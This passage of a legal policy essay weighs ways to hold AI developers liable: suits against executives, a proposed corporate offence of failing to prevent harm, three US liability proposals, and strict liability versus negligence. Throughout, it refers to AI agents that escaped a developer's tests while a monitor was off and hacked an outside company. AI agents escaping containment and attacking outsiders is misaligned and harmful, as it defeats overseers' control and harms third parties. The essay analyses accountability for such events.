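Florida wants Altman to pay personally. An executive is generally liable for wrongs he took part in, but not simply because he runs the company. The Florida Attorney General therefore alleges that Altman chose which ChatGPT features went into production and pushed out the ChatGPT-4o model without enough safety review. The state accuses him of gross negligence, among other things, and reserves the right to seek punitive damages.

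None of these allegations concerns containment. To hold Altman liable for the July attack, a plaintiff would need evidence that he helped decide on the restart or the lack of monitoring, and nobody has published any. The rule also gives executives a reason to stay away from safety decisions, because a chief executive who reads every incident report takes a greater personal risk than one who asks not to see them.

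Personal liability is a much weaker penalty if the company pays. Companies commonly reimburse their executives' legal costs and buy insurance to cover claims against them. A $1 million judgment against a chief executive then becomes a $1 million expense for a company that earns billions. A legislature that wanted executives to pay the penalty themselves would have to restrict both reimbursement and insurance.

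Criminal law partly solves the problem of deliberate ignorance. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the US Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president after rats had infested one of its warehouses. The government had to prove only that he had the authority to prevent or correct the violation and failed to do so, not that he had taken part in it. He could have defended himself by showing that he was powerless to prevent or correct it. He was fined only $250, but the conviction was criminal. A similar rule for AI would make it riskier for an executive to ignore incident reports.

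Florida is also conducting a criminal investigation into OpenAI. According to a Florida Attorney General press release, it began after prosecutors read ChatGPT's conversations with the gunman in a 2025 shooting at Florida State University that killed two people. The investigation does not concern escaped agents.

### A crime of failing to prevent harm

Prosecutors would struggle to charge OpenAI over the July attack, because hacking offences require intent and an AI agent is not a legal person. *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* (Slabe, 2026) proposes a new offence for companies. The prosecution would have to prove that an AI system caused harm above a threshold set by statute, and that the defendant had developed and deployed the system. Deployment would include internal use, so an experimental model would count. The company could escape conviction by proving that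 it had taken reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence.

Slabe's model is a British law under which a large organisation commits an offence if someone acting for it commits fraud for its benefit, unless it proves that it had reasonable procedures to prevent the fraud. The organisation has to prove this defence because it holds the evidence. If OpenAI faced such a charge over the July attack, it would have to explain in public why it left its monitor off and who approved the restart. If the jurors thought the precautions were as likely to be reasonable as unreasonable, OpenAI would lose.

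The law professor Mihailis Diamantis would instead treat a company's AI like an employee, so that its actions counted as the company's own. Slabe objects that this makes the quality of the safeguards irrelevant to guilt. A court would also have to infer a state of mind from patterns in the AI's behaviour, and METR's investigation shows how much work it can take to study what hundreds of agents did.

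Slabe's defence protects a careful company, but an ordinarily careless one could still be convicted. He describes the proposal as essentially a negligence offence with the burden of proof reversed. Anthropic could commit it through a misunderstanding with a contractor about an internet connection, if the harm was serious enough. Slabe rejects strict criminal liability partly because convicting a company that did everything right would weaken the condemnation a conviction expresses. Convicting a company for an ordinary mistake would also weaken it, though less. Britain's offence of corporate manslaughter requires a gross breach of duty, and a similar requirement here would reserve convictions for the worst conduct.

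A conviction can change how a company operates in ways that compensation cannot. Slabe suggests that courts could order a company to withdraw a model or withhold a capability, or put it on probation while it builds a supervised compliance programme. In 2024, TD Bank pleaded guilty to failing to maintain adequate controls against money laundering. It paid about $3 billion in total, and a regulator capped the assets of its US retail banks. An equivalent cap on an AI developer could stop it from training larger models until inspectors approved its containment.

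### Three proposals for civil liability

Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have introduced the AI Agent Accountability Act, which would make developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*). Representative Lori Trahan has drafted the CLAIM Act on harm caused by AI agents. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, has published a model bill for legislatures to adopt.

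| Proposal | Who would be liable | Fault required | Consequences | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley–Murphy | Developers and users of agents | Recklessness, under the plan Hawley announced | Civil liability and criminal penalties for hacking | Introduced in the Senate |
| CLAIM Act | Developers | Clarifies the rules to make claims by third parties easier | Lawsuits by third parties | Draft, announced in October 2026 |
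| Future of Life Institute | Developers of the most powerful models | None, if the harm is catastrophic | Compensation, plus civil penalties sought by an attorney general | Model bill |

Hawley's plan would make companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). The plan is weaker than it sounds because recklessness is harder to prove than negligence and, in California, harder to prove than gross negligence. It would help mainly by making clear that hacking penalties apply to AI companies. Hugging Face would still need evidence that OpenAI knew of the danger when it restarted its tests.

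Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that Trahan's draft would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. For a company like Hugging Face, the most useful change would be an exception to the economic loss rule, because making negligence easier to prove would achieve little if a court still refused to compensate a purely financial loss.

The model bill is the only one of the three that clearly imposes strict liability, but Hugging Face could not use it either. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) sets the bill's threshold at 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion in property damage or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. Hugging Face's hypothetical $4 million loss is 0.4% of the financial threshold. Because harm can accumulate over 12 months, 1,000 incidents of $1 million each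 would meet that threshold, even though a single accident costing $900 million would not.

The threshold exempts small mistakes from strict liability, but imposes it where developers are least able to pay. The institute's outline makes all developers of a model jointly liable, which helps if one of them is rich, but it does not mention compulsory insurance.

None of the proposals is close to becoming law. At a Senate hearing on 30 September, most of Hawley's fellow Republicans stressed competition with China. Federal bills that have not passed by January 2027 will lapse when the current Congress ends.

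### Strict liability or negligence

At the same hearing, the law professor Paul Ohm urged Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers. Its most obvious advantage is that victims would not have to find out what went wrong inside the company. Hugging Face would have to prove that OpenAI's agents caused its loss, which OpenAI admits, but it would not have to prove that a particular monitor would have stopped them.

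Strict liability also gives developers a reason to look for new precautions. Suppose a developer takes every known precaution, but each of its tests still has a 0.5% chance of an escape that costs outsiders $5 million. If it runs 1,000 tests a year, the expected harm is $25 million a year. The developer would owe nothing under negligence law, because it was careful, but would expect to pay the full $25 million under strict liability. It would therefore be willing to spend $3 million on research that could halve the risk. A victim suing for negligence could argue that the developer should have done this research, but would have trouble proving what the research would have found.

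Ramakrishnan prefers negligence largely because AI developers receive only part of the benefit of their work. Suppose one of these tests is worth $60,000 to society after running costs, the developer receives only $15,000 of that, and the expected harm is $25,000. Society would gain $35,000 on balance, but a strictly liable developer would expect to lose $10,000 and would cancel the test. A court applying negligence law could decide that running the test carefully was reasonable. A government could also solve the problem by paying developers for useful tests, but it would have to know which ones were useful.

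He would change negligence law to help victims. He would let some cases reach a jury without detailed evidence of carelessness, and he would extend developers' duty of care to economic and emotional injuries when a model behaves much like a serious human wrongdoer. The broader duty would give Hugging Face a way around the economic loss rule. Together, the changes would remove much of the practical advantage of strict liability, since a hacking victim could get to trial with little more than proof of the hack. The remaining disagreement is about who should pay when an agent escapes even though its developer was careful.

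Strict liability seems the better rule when a model escapes from a developer's own tests. The developer decides how many tests to run and how to contain them, while outsiders have no say and are usually strangers to the developer. The case for negligence is stronger when customers misuse a model that many others use productively, because the developer has less control and much more of the benefit goes to other people.

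Models with downloadable weights are the hardest case. Weights are the numbers that make a trained model work, and once a developer publishes them, it cannot take them back, monitor how people use them or switch the model off. The Future of Life Institute would make a developer strictly liable for five years for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm from such a release, including harm from modified versions. This would discourage dangerous releases, but it could also discourage American companies from publishing weights that researchers and small businesses use, while a foreign developer with no American assets could publish similar ones and never pay. The institute would exempt universities and companies that only use a model, but they would still be worse off if fewer models became available.

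Neither rule encourages openness about incidents. Under strict liability, compensation does not depend on what a developer knew, so the developer has less reason to avoid investigating risks. But reporting an escape could still lead to a claim. Ramakrishnan concludes that liability alone is inadequate, and that government bodies or independent experts need the power to check how developers investigate and reduce risks.

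### What gross negligence would still decide

Strict liability determines who pays compensation, but not how much a developer should pay beyond it. If an escaped agent did $1 billion of damage to a hospital network, the victims could recover that amount without proving fault. To get punitive damages, they would still have to prove gross negligence in Texas or malice in California. A one-to-one ratio of punitive damages to compensation could add another $1 billion.

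Gross negligence would also matter outside the strict liability rule. Under the Future of Life Institute's bill, a business customer that lost $5 million would still rely on existing law, and might need to prove gross negligence to overcome a liability cap in its contract. An insurer could refuse to cover a developer's gross negligence if the policy excluded it. Regulators and prosecutors would also consider how bad the conduct was when deciding whether to seek a larger penalty or a conviction.

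But under strict liability, fewer victims would have a reason to investigate. If a company could recover its losses by proving only that OpenAI's agents had caused them, it would probably take the money, and the public might never learn who approved the restart on 7 July.
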